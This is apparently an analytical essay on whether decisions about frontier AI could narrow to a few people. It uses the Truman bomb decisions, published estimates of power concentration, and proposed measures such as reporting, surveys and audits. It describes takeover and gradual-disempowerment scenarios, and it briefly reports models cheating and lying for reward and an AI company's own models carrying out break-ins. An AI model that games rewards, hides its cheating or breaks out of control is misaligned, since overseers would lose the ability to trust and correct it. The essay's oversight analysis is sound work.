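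Meanwhile the secret was coming out. A senator mentioned the weapon on television on 1 November, and the *Washington Post* reported it on 18 November. Truman told the attorney general and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, to stop the leaks. By mid-January the dispute was on the front page of the *New York Times*. McMahon and most of his committee strongly favoured the bomb.

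The special committee went to see Truman at about 12:35 on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal argued that the government should first reconsider its reliance on weapons of mass destruction. Truman interrupted to say that the public excitement left him no choice, and the group was out of his office before 12:45.

In this case Congress's involvement made Truman less cautious, so involving more people in a decision does not necessarily slow down a dangerous technology. But legislators and the public did not have equal access to the arguments. The commissioners had urged Truman in November to give the country the basic facts, but he gave it none for two months. Voters might still have wanted the bomb if they had known those facts.

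Truman's announcement did little to make later decisions more open. The day he made it, he told Lilienthal in a letter (*President's Secretary's Files*, 1950) to release no further official information on the project. In March, after learning that Fuchs was a spy, he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

Acheson also left the commission's chairman out of a new study of nuclear strategy, partly because the commission would have had to tell the Joint Committee about it. An AI company could respond to a reporting law in the same way, by not involving anyone who has a duty to report.

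### How many people took part

| | Using the atomic bomb, 1945 | Developing the hydrogen bomb, 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Knew | Leading scientists and officials, but few of the 120,000 workers; seven or eight members of Congress in 1944 | Many weapons scientists and officials; the Joint Committee; newspaper readers by January |
| Consulted | About 18: the Interim Committee, its four scientists, four industrialists, General George Marshall and Groves | About 19: eight scientific advisers, five commissioners, Acheson, Johnson and four military chiefs |
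| Decided | Truman; Stimson could change the targets | Truman; possibly Acheson |

These counts leave out staff, foreign governments and people who gave unsolicited advice. If a person counts only when their refusal would have changed the decision, Truman is the only certain decider in either case. Acheson may have been a second in 1950, because Truman would have received a two-to-one recommendation to wait if Acheson had sided with Lilienthal.

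The Atomic Energy Act therefore did not noticeably increase the number of people consulted, but it did let Congress apply pressure before the decision.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The atomic bomb was easier to hide because the United States was in a declared war. After a colleague told a reporter about the hidden $800 million, House Speaker Sam Rayburn told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter didn't. The hydrogen bomb debate took place without a declared war, and it reached the newspapers before Truman decided. AI companies cannot count on wartime loyalty or censorship, so decisions over frontier AI are less likely to narrow to very few people.

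State ownership has a more mixed effect. A government can prosecute people who reveal its secrets, while a private company can usually only dismiss or sue them. But Truman had to face voters, and after 1946 the Joint Committee had a right to know what the weapons laboratories were doing. No committee of Congress has such a broad right to information about private AI research, so company leaders could leave elected officials out altogether.

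AI also differs from the bomb in that companies need to sell it, which works against decisions narrowing to a few people unless the companies keep their best models in-house. Lilienthal and his colleagues expected to detect the first Soviet test of a hydrogen bomb, but a model doing research inside a company sets off no comparable event that outsiders could detect.

AI's smaller workforce makes narrowing more likely than it was for the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project needed 120,000 people, enough to make members of Congress curious. A leading AI company needs far fewer, and automated research could reduce the number further. For now, though, AI researchers know much more about what they are building than the workers at Oak Ridge did, and they can take their skills to a competitor.

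Decision-makers also had more time to reconsider the hydrogen bomb. One commissioner, Henry Smyth, told the Joint Committee in January 1950 that three months of deliberation had not seriously delayed the work, and the United States did not test a full-scale device until November 1952. Three months would matter much more in AI if progress stays as fast as it has been.

Two cases chosen because they were secret and momentous cannot show how often such decisions narrow to a few people. They aren't independent either, since Truman made both decisions and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant advised on both. Someone who looked instead at the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding in 1971 after public opposition, might conclude that outsiders usually get their way.

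## How likely the narrowing is, and the case against it

Nobody seems to have published a probability that very few people will make the key decisions in the final months before transformative AI. The existing estimates are of the chance that a few people take lasting control of the future, which would come later and matter more.

### The published estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026 by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), gives the most detailed estimate. It puts the probability that control of the future ends up with fewer than 25 people at about 23%, provided that superintelligence arrives this century and someone solves the alignment problem. Solving alignment here means getting AI systems to reliably do what their controllers want. The less likely these conditions are, the less this estimate adds to the overall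 risk. If there is a 50% chance that both hold, for example, it adds about 11.5 percentage points.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The company would contribute the best models, and the government would contribute the army and the police. Such a partnership could start in the way Kokotajlo argues, with company leaders bringing in the president for protection.

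Routes that involve only a company leader have a combined probability of about 8%, mainly because the leader has to get past his own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this a little, because officials moved to use drastic powers within days of a refusal.

nonplus describes the ranges around these numbers as wide. They mix gut estimates with a simple model, but the inputs to the model are also gut estimates, only more detailed ones. A model like this can stop someone from holding estimates that contradict each other, but it can't add evidence.

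Small disagreements about the inputs also make a large difference to the result. If a route has three steps, each with a 50% chance, the whole route has a 12.5% chance. At 70% per step it has a 34% chance, and at 30% less than 3%. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* advises looking hard at the pathways and assumptions behind any risk estimate that seems precise. Its two writers admit they have no special knowledge of AI, but they spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. The advice is good, and nonplus makes it easier to follow by explaining each route and listing the questions whose answers would most change the estimates.

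The AI Futures Project thinks company heads would be well placed to seize power, and in 2025 it published a scenario in which one of them does. Its team members' guesses at the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator ranged from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not take over themselves. That is a tenfold difference among people who work together and presumably agree about most of the technology.

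### How a few people could decide for months and then lose control

A small group could make every key decision for six months and then lose its power or have to share it. Truman and a handful of advisers decided to use the atomic bomb, but within about a year Congress had created a civilian commission and its own committee to oversee the weapons.

For temporary control to become permanent, several more things have to go the group's way:

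- The AI system has to obey the group, and keep obeying it as it builds more capable successors.
- The group has to use its lead before a competitor or a foreign government catches up.
- The state must not take the system away from the group, unless the group already controls the state.
- The members must not turn on one another.

A group that seized one government in a coup would still have to deal with all the others. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

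On the other hand, AI might make control last longer. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could produce states more stable and totalitarian than any before, because rulers would need fewer and fewer people. This is plausible once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials as well as researchers. But automating the work of soldiers and officials may take years longer than automating AI research, and the group would be vulnerable in the meantime.

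The chance of narrowing could also be lower than 23%, because power could become concentrated decades after transformative AI arrives, even if many people took part in the decisions beforehand. But nonplus's estimate leaves out cases where a few people make all the key decisions and then lose control to the AI system because the alignment problem remains unsolved.

Calculating the probability of the narrowing from this estimate requires two further guesses: *s*, the share of lasting-control cases that begin with a narrowing in the final months, and *q*, the chance that such a narrowing turns into lasting control. On nonplus's assumptions, the probability of the narrowing is 0.23 × *s* / *q*.

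| Lasting control that began with a narrowing (*s*) | Narrowings that turn into lasting control (*q*) | Implied probability of a narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 50% | 37% |
| 50% | 25% | 46% |
| 80% | 25% | 74% |

Nobody has measured *s* or *q*, so the table mostly shows how little we can conclude from the 23%. But a *q* of 50% looks high, because so much has to go right for the group. The narrowing is therefore probably a good deal more likely than lasting control by the same few people.

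### Rival companies

A company that tried to dictate terms to everyone else would soon face a competitor with a similar system. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other, and that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable.

This is a good objection to the idea that one company will rule, and it is probably part of why nonplus's figure for company leaders is low. It is a weaker objection to the narrowing, because three companies can each leave their key decisions to eight people. Competition lets customers and employees go elsewhere, but it doesn't give them a say in what any company does with an unreleased model.

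The companies may also not stay close in capability. A lead of a few months matters little at today's pace but could matter a lot if AI systems did most of the research. Cotra thinks the situation would be especially precarious if AI systems started rapidly improving one another, even if they did what their owners wanted.

### Revenue from released models

AI companies need to sell their models to pay for computing power, so they can't keep everything in-house. OpenAI was reportedly earning close to $70 billion a year by September, and giving that up would be very expensive.

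But a company can sell one model while it uses the next one for research. This already happens in the weeks before every release, when people customers have never heard of decide how the new model is used internally. The need for revenue limits how long a company can hold back its best model, but it may still be able to do so for six weeks or three months.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic complied by shutting them off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*. Anthropic survived and listed on the stock market a few months later. But the interruption lasted a few weeks at most, so it is weak evidence of what a year without new releases would do.

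### Open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. R1 came out about six weeks after o1 and about four months after the preview of o1. If open models continue to follow that quickly, no small group can keep a capability to itself for long.

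OpenAI must have had o1 for some time before the preview, though, so the lag behind its best internal system, which is the lag that matters for the narrowing, was longer than four months. An open model lets outsiders study roughly what the leading companies had some months ago, and perhaps show that a company's safety claims are wrong, but it doesn't let them stop the company from using a newer model.

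Open models would be a stronger objection if being slightly behind mattered less. 80,000 Hours suggests it could matter less if progress came to depend less on expensive initial training and more on the computing power a model uses while working on a problem. More companies might then reach the frontier. But the richest companies could also buy the most computing power, so it isn't obvious that control would be spread more widely.

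### Leaks

AI companies leak, as other large organisations do. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete, describes a November 2026 Axios report based on unnamed sources. The sources claimed that industry executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. The report also mentioned an old product slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

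That slide was several years old by the time the report appeared, which is a reason to doubt that leaks will prevent a narrowing. A leak about a key decision helps only if it comes out while the decision is still open and reaches someone who can act on it. The whistleblower at OpenBrain in *AI 2027* manages this, but real leakers may not.

Leaking may also get harder. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root out officials who leak, stall or refuse to cooperate. A company could do much the same to its staff, since it owns their computers and can read their messages. It could credibly justify this surveillance by citing the security reasons for secrecy.

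### Why rulers who replace their staff still need engineers

Political scientist Seva Gunitsky and security expert Bruce Schneier raised a different objection in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. Gunitsky explains that dictators have never been able to trust capable subordinates, because a general who wins wars can also lead a coup. Many dictators therefore pick loyal mediocrities and end up with a badly run state. AI seems to offer a way out, since a ruler could use it to watch his subordinates more closely or replace them.

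A ruler who relies on AI still needs people to build, maintain and retrain it. He can't judge this technical work, so he comes to depend on a small group of engineers who control what he sees. They could delay a warning about a rebellion by a few hours without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call them digital praetorians, after the Roman guard that protected emperors and eventually sold the throne.

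Russia already treats such people with care. When its IT specialists started leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government couldn't know which of them it would need later, so it tried to keep them all by offering deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

Subordinates can also resist being monitored. A Chinese system called Zero Trust searched more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was watching. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) adds that even a regime that sees everything needs people to enforce its orders, and these people can refuse.

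All this makes it less likely that one person could rule alone. But a ruler who replaces 10,000 officials with 20 engineers has still greatly narrowed the group. Lian's point about enforcement also applies less to AI companies, because a chief executive can let a new model run the company's research without having anyone arrested.

The objection is weakest in the final months because it depends on AI systems needing people to run them. Gunitsky expects this to stay true for the foreseeable future, though he mentions that a prominent AI researcher told him the systems would soon be fully autonomous. If that researcher is right, the engineers would lose their leverage, just as Forethought expects employees to lose theirs when leaders stop needing their cooperation.

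### How power could narrow without a seizure

AI progress may be so gradual that there are no distinct final months before transformative AI. Lawmakers would then have years to react, and employees would keep some leverage for longer. The steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is fairly consistent with this. But a steady doubling still adds more each year than the year before, and Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within the next year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything.

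Slow progress wouldn't necessarily keep power spread out either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought described how power could concentrate without a coup. In her example, the United States still holds elections, but political parties use AI systems run by big technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the systems favour people who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever promises the best state handouts. Most people are getting richer and don't object, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

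Hadshar's main reason is that AI may eventually do all economically valuable work, which would leave most people with no labour to bargain with. Turning money into work would also become much easier. A billionaire who wants 100,000 people to do something has to find, persuade and organise them, and some will refuse. With AI, the billionaire just pays for more copies. Hadshar wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its present level, and she allows for milder outcomes in which a fairly broad set of organisations is in charge.

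Her account makes it harder to count who decides. 80,000 Hours gives an invented example in which a council of nine oversees all American AI development, and one company, Apex, holds three seats. AI systems from Apex and another company write most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, so the other members can vote but have little real authority.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that humanity could lose its influence without anyone trying to seize power. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they depended on people taking part. Once machines outcompete people at nearly everything, decision-makers come under pressure to involve fewer humans, and competitors displace those who resist. If that is right, even the small group at the top might not stay in charge, because a chief executive who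 insisted on making her own decisions would lose to one who left them to AI.

Gradual progress is a good argument against a narrowing over a few months, but a much weaker one against a narrowing over ten or twenty years, which would be harder to notice.

### Whether small groups decide worse

The narrowing would matter less if small groups decided well. They have some advantages, but fewer chances to catch a mistake. If three reviewers work independently and each has an even chance of spotting a flaw, all three will miss it one time in eight. Ten reviewers will all miss it about one time in a thousand. Extra reviewers help only if they examine the evidence themselves, since ten people who read the same misleading summary are no more likely to catch the flaw than one.

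Mistakes are also easy to make in AI. According to Christiano, today's training methods produce models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, so a small team could easily believe it had fixed a problem it had only hidden.

Self-interest makes this worse. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why companies that gain from moving first should decide when a capability is too dangerous. Each company can tell itself it is acting responsibly, because a competitor would carry on if it stopped. An outsider with no shares in the company and no rival to beat would find that excuse less persuasive.

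A small group might also make a good decision that it had no right to make. Obsolete argues that nobody voted to build AGI, and that a legitimate process would start by asking people whether they want it at all. Letting the public suggest changes to a model's values would come too late. This seems right for decisions about goals and limits, because people disagree about them. Breakthrough Journal points out that armies around the world are building AI weapons to kill people, even though programming AI not to kill people sounds uncontroversial.

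Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that no amount of scientific progress or economic growth would be worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy. This is a strong reason to fear lasting control, but a weaker reason to fear a group that decides for three months and then has to answer for what it did, provided its decisions can still be reversed.

#### The case for keeping the group small

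Small groups can agree quickly. *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, by the economist Kaushik Basu, compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Escaping the dilemma takes an agreement, which is easier to reach with fewer parties. Three companies form three pairs that need to trust each other, while twenty form 190. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Altman promised to do the same, and neither had to wait for a vote.

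The other advantage is that fewer people could misuse the system. Suppose each organisation with a copy of a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of misusing it or letting someone steal it. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 5% with five organisations and about 63% with 100.

This is a strong argument for limiting who holds the weights, but it doesn't show that few people should decide. A judge or a committee of Congress could have the power to delay a training run without having a copy of the model. Most of the safety that comes from a small group would remain if many more people could block or delay a decision.

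Basu also offers a reason to doubt that a single holder is safest. The only use of atomic bombs in war came while the United States had a monopoly on them, and restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others had built their own. This is one case, and even after the bomb spread, only a few countries had it. The Soviet bomb also pushed Truman towards developing the hydrogen bomb, so competition can restrain the use of a weapon and still speed up its development. The lesson is even harder to apply to AI, because companies already use their systems while they develop the next ones.

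### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, a proposal to slow AI development and distribute power over it more widely. Earlier, when discussing its chief-executive scenario, the project said it was working on a plan for the US and China to coordinate without relying on unverified trust. Its members think a race against China would probably end badly, but expect many of the people in charge to be more optimistic.

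A slowdown would give lawmakers, courts, investors and employees more time to act. Lawmakers, for example, might need a year. If the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete rose from two months to 12, that length would only double during that year, instead of growing 64-fold. Companies would also have longer to find mistakes before a model helped build its successor.

But somebody has to enforce the slowdown, and a government that can shut down a training run anywhere in the country has a great deal of power over AI. It could use that power to favour one company or to build a system of its own. AI development might then get safer while control over it narrowed, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. An agreement between two presidents could have the same effect on a larger scale.

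Verification would reduce this danger somewhat. If American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's data centres, at least two groups that do not answer to the same person would know about a large training run while it was under way. Each would have good reason to object if the other side cheated, but less reason if both governments agreed not to tell their own legislatures. A plan meant to spread power would therefore have to specify who else gets the inspectors' reports and what they can do with them.

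## What evidence would show the narrowing

At some companies, so few people already hold formal authority over frontier AI that their number could hardly fall much further. A narrowing would therefore be visible mainly in its effects on everyone else. Fewer of them could use the newest model or find out who had approved it, and their objections would stop changing decisions.

Outsiders can see a little of the evidence that would show a narrowing, and employees can see more. Nobody counts the rest, although some would be easy to count.

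### What to count

The most direct measure is how many people can use a company's newest system. A useful count would include only staff who can run the system on tasks they choose, because someone who only knows its code name can't check what the leadership claims about it. No leading company seems to publish this number. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff "heavily" use an unreleased system called Model 2, which could mean fifty people or two thousand.

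The number of people who must approve a decision is easier to find, at least on paper. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Those two bodies have to approve the assessment only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risk other developers already create. So a decision usually needs the approval of two people, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who might find it hard to refuse the chief executive.

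Objections matter most when someone raises them before a decision and the decision then changes. Anthropic doesn't publish a count of these, but it has most of the information needed for one. Under the same policy, the staff who write a risk report collect comments from colleagues. The two deciders see these comments before they approve the report, and the board and the trust receive them later. An auditor could probably list the objections in a week and ask how each was handled.

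Objections from outside are sometimes public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February finding on its model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic used the model differently as a result.

A company can't hide for long that it has closed a safety team. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligent systems, less than a year after announcing it. But if leaders keep a team and stop asking for its advice, only insiders would notice.

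The last two signs involve the government. In May the newsletter X-Risk Daily (2026) carried a headline about a Trump administration proposal to curb leaks by having all federal workers sign non-disclosure agreements. The proposal was not specific to AI, but it would presumably cover officials who deal with AI companies. As for private meetings, The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, relayed that Amodei had met Hegseth at the Pentagon on 24 February. The public heard about the meeting within a day, but the two sides were in open dispute at the time, and a friendlier meeting might have gone unreported.

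| What to count | Who can see it | Latest known value | Change that would matter | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can use the newest system | Insiders only | Staff use Anthropic's Model 2 "heavily"; no number | A fall from hundreds to a few dozen | Protection against theft |
| People whose approval a key decision needs | Rules: public. Practice: insiders only | Usually two at Anthropic | The company drops a required approval | An emergency calls for speed |
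| Objections that changed a decision | Nobody measures it | None | A year of objections and no changes | Staff fix problems before anyone has to object |
| Outside evaluators' access | Public in outline | Six METR staff at Anthropic; four groups at OpenAI | Evaluators can no longer examine the newest system or talk to staff | New security rules after an accident |
| Safety bodies closed or bypassed | Closures: public. Bypassing: insiders only | OpenAI closed one team in May 2024; no full tally | Leaders go ahead against a body's written advice | The same people do the same work elsewhere |
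| New classification or staff restrictions | Partly public | Proposed agreements for federal workers, May 2026 | The government classifies a company's research | Foreign spying |
| Meetings between company heads and officials without published records | Nobody measures it | No count; the press reported one Pentagon meeting in February | Regular private meetings just before key decisions | Ordinary contract talks |

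### Measuring who really decides

These counts could all stay the same while real authority passed to AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and its effects. One is a survey that staff would fill in whenever the company makes a major decision, such as starting a training run. They would report whether an AI system drew up the options, drafted the memo or made recommendations that people adopted with few changes. Another is a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval.

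METR (2026) found that AI agents at leading companies are weak at strategic judgment, so people probably still make most of these decisions. But managers can still rely on poor advice, especially when they are busy.

Chan and colleagues warn that if companies come to need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities. But none of their 14 measures counts how many people could have stopped a decision. The survey could easily include that question, since it would already be part of the approval process.

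One proposed measure is the number of researchers, but it could mislead. Human work may become more valuable before full automation, so a company might keep hiring until quite late. A rise in staff numbers would then be weak evidence that employees still had any influence, and a fall could be due to a shortage of money.

A different proposal would test whether the people in charge understand what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick an experiment or a change to a model and question the staff responsible for it, as in the oral defence of a thesis. The staff would have to answer without help from AI. If they failed, work on that item would stop until they could explain it, and after repeated failures their unit would lose permission to release anything.

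The auditors would question researchers, but they could also put similar questions to the two people at Anthropic who approve risk reports. If neither could explain the main evidence without an AI summary, their approval would be a much weaker check. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on automated research without naming a level at which they would slow down. None of the figures measure whether staff understand the work.

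### Why a common sign proves little

A sign is good evidence of a narrowing only if it would be much rarer if no narrowing were happening. Restricted access is not good evidence, because any company that fears theft has a reason to restrict access.

Suppose the probability of a narrowing is 30%, so that among 1,000 companies, decisions narrow at 300 and stay broader at 700. Suppose also that 80% of the first group and 50% of the second restrict access to their newest model. Then 590 companies restrict access, and decisions narrow at 240 of them. A company that restricts access therefore has a 41% chance of being one where decisions narrow.

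Suppose a more drastic event, such as leaders overriding a safety body's written refusal, happens in 50% of cases where decision-making narrows and 5% of cases where it doesn't.

| Sign | Narrowing cases with the sign (of 300) | Other cases with the sign (of 700) | Probability of narrowing if the sign appears | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | 240 | 350 | 41% | 15% |
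| Overriding a written refusal | 150 | 35 | 81% | 18% |

All of these inputs are illustrations, including the 30%. Nobody has the data to estimate them.

With these inputs, open access lowers the probability of a narrowing by 15 percentage points, while restricted access raises it by only 11. Outsiders would therefore learn something useful if they could confirm that a company let hundreds of employees use its newest model.

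Weak signs of narrowing are rarely independent, so adding them up can overstate its probability. Five signs as common as restricted access would raise the probability from 30% to 82% if they were independent, but only to about 41% if one accident caused them all, because together they would be worth little more than one sign. After a break-in by its own agents, for example, a company might limit access, tighten the rules for evaluators and tell staff to say less, in the same month and for the same reason. Anthropic did something like this in August, when it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to accept a set of best practices, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

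### Anthropic's decision to keep Model 2 in-house

On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had a model somewhat more capable than its best released one and did not plan to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Applying the signs to this decision leaves many gaps:

| What to count | What is public | What remains unclear |
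|---|---|---|
| People who can use Model 2 | Staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and producing data | How many people, and on which teams |
| Approvals | The policy names two deciders | Whether anyone else could have refused |
| Objections that changed the decision | None | Whether anyone objected |
| Evaluators' access | The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the risk report | Whether an outsider tested the model before staff relied on it |
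| Safety bodies | No report that Anthropic closed or bypassed one | Whether the board's safety and risk committee discussed the model |
| Staff restrictions | At least 200 employees have to receive the full risk report | What they may say about it outside |
| Meetings with officials | None | Whether Anthropic told any official before August |

Only the approvals row contains the number it was meant to report, and that number comes from a rule, so Anthropic may have involved many more people in practice. California's emergency office might also have received one of the confidential summaries that state law requires.

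Zvi suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 in-house because it is specialised for the company's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, which he equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

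Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep a model that is unusually good at AI research for themselves. But a sensible company would use such a model in-house even if hundreds of people shared in its decisions. As another illustration, if companies held back such a model in 80% of cases with narrowing and 60% of cases without it, learning that they had done so would raise the probability of narrowing from 30% to 36%.

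The timing matters more, because anyone who first heard of Model 2 from the risk report heard too late to object before staff were using it. The report described the situation on 15 July, and outsiders read about it 30 days later, the longest delay the policy allows.

The figure of 200 employees is somewhat reassuring because it is eight times the threshold of 25. But these employees get the final report, so some of them may not hear of a decision until the chief executive has made it. Zvi says the trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, and thinks it should next time.

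More of the table might be filled in later, because the policy requires Anthropic to explain in its next report how it decided to use certain riskier models in-house between reports. If Anthropic named everyone who could have refused approval, outsiders could compare the rule with the practice.

### Why silence is ambiguous

A narrowing is hard to detect mainly because it also removes the people who would report it. If no employee objects in public for six months, everyone may be satisfied, or the people who would have objected may no longer know enough to do so or may be afraid of losing their jobs.

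Sometimes the company doesn't know either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so there was no record for anyone to notice. For most of that time, Anthropic probably said nothing because it didn't know.

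Asking a company directly helps a little. On 10 August, several members of Congress wrote to Anthropic asking for the logs and other details of the three break-ins by its models (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from the same office lists questions the members thought Anthropic had not fully answered, such as whether there had been only three incidents and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. An incomplete answer is more informative than silence on a subject nobody has raised, but a company that expects lawsuits also has a good legal reason to say little.

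Companies' silence about who approves internal use of their AI is useful evidence of narrowing only if people expect them to report it. Suppose companies say nothing in 95% of cases where decisions narrow to very few people and in 90% of cases where they don't. Silence would then raise the probability of narrowing from 30% to 31%. If companies had promised the information by a fixed date, and missed that date in 30% of cases with narrowing and 5% of cases without it, a missed date would raise the probability from 30% to 72%.

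### Regular reports

Anthropic's risk reports come fairly close to this. The policy requires one every three to six months, so after the August report another was due by mid-February 2027. Outsiders can notice if it fails to appear without knowing anything about the company's models.

Another rule gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. This rule is less useful as a signal because outsiders don't know when Anthropic makes such a determination, so they can't tell whether it has missed the deadline.

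Anthropic can also change the schedule, and its policy is easier to rewrite than a law would be. The company's own rules require the board to approve changes to the policy and the company to publish them, so quietly dropping the reports would break those rules. But Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the arrangement rests on trust because the company can rewrite the policy's contents at any time.

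A report can arrive on time and still leave out important information, so it would help if companies answered the same few questions in every edition: how many people can use the newest system, how many could have stopped its internal use, and how many objections led to a change. If a company answered "640" to one question and left it blank in the next report, readers would notice immediately.

Stix and colleagues want companies to write a system card before internal use of a model begins and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. They also propose an internal board to oversee decisions about internal use. The card would at least provide a dated record, so an auditor could later check whether the board had seen it before staff started using the model. A board made up entirely of the chief executive's subordinates would add little oversight, though.

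Outsiders also need to be able to publish without the company's consent. One precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's own account, they could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Under similar terms, an evaluator could at least publish that a company had refused to give a number.

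### Surveys of employees

A company can report a reassuring number, so someone should also ask its staff. The Future of Life Institute (2025) already asks companies about their whistleblowing policies, but the companies answer for themselves. In a protected survey, an outside body would question employees directly and publish only totals, and the company would never see individual answers.

METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April about how they use AI at work, so surveys of this size are feasible. Larger samples also give more precise estimates. If half of 16 randomly chosen employees say they can use the newest model, the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 72%. With 349 respondents, the range is 45% to 55%.

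A survey is most useful for measuring how many people don't know who made a decision. If only 20 people know who approved a training run, hundreds of others can still report that they don't know. A rise in the share giving that answer from 30% to 90% within a year would be a strong sign of narrowing, and no whistleblower would have to reveal a secret.

However, employees may sincerely say they use the newest model because they have never heard of a newer one. Computing records could expose this, because a model that does a lot of work uses a lot of chips. Forethought wants companies to share how they use their computing power, and Chan and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward for companies to track. If half of a company's internal computing went to a model that no respondent had named, the auditors would know to ask about that model.

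Employees might also suspect that managers could identify them. A total for a team of four people would not keep their answers anonymous, so the outside body would have to combine results from small teams. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, some people may not answer honestly, whatever they are promised.

### Confidential reports to legislators

Companies have fair reasons not to publish everything. Chan and colleagues rate information about AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting instead, possibly with only industry-wide totals.

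A total across companies can hide a narrowing at one of them. If 500 people have access to the newest model at each of five companies, and one company cuts its number to 10, the total falls only from 2,500 to 2,010. Legislators would need the figure for each company, or at least the lowest one.

Reports to legislators could include names, dates and the text of objections, which neither a public report nor a survey could safely do. But the public could not tell whether the legislators had received anything alarming or done anything about it. A committee could partly solve this by announcing each quarter which companies had sent a complete report, while keeping the contents secret.

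Regular public reports seem the best place to start, because they cost little to produce and anyone can see when one is missing. They depend on the company's honesty, but surveys could check them fairly quickly. Confidential reports would add the most detail, though only for legislators with the staff to understand them and some power to act.

### What would count against the claim

The clearest evidence against narrowing would be a successful refusal, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stopping a training run that Altman wanted. If this would happen in 5% of cases where decisions narrow and 30% of cases where they don't, seeing it once would lower the probability of narrowing from 30% to about 7%.

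Several other observations would point the same way:

- Employees raise written objections to the internal use of a model, and the company changes its plan before it goes ahead.
- Evaluators publish a warning while a decision is still open, and the company follows their advice at some cost to itself.
- A court or regulator delays a training run before it begins.
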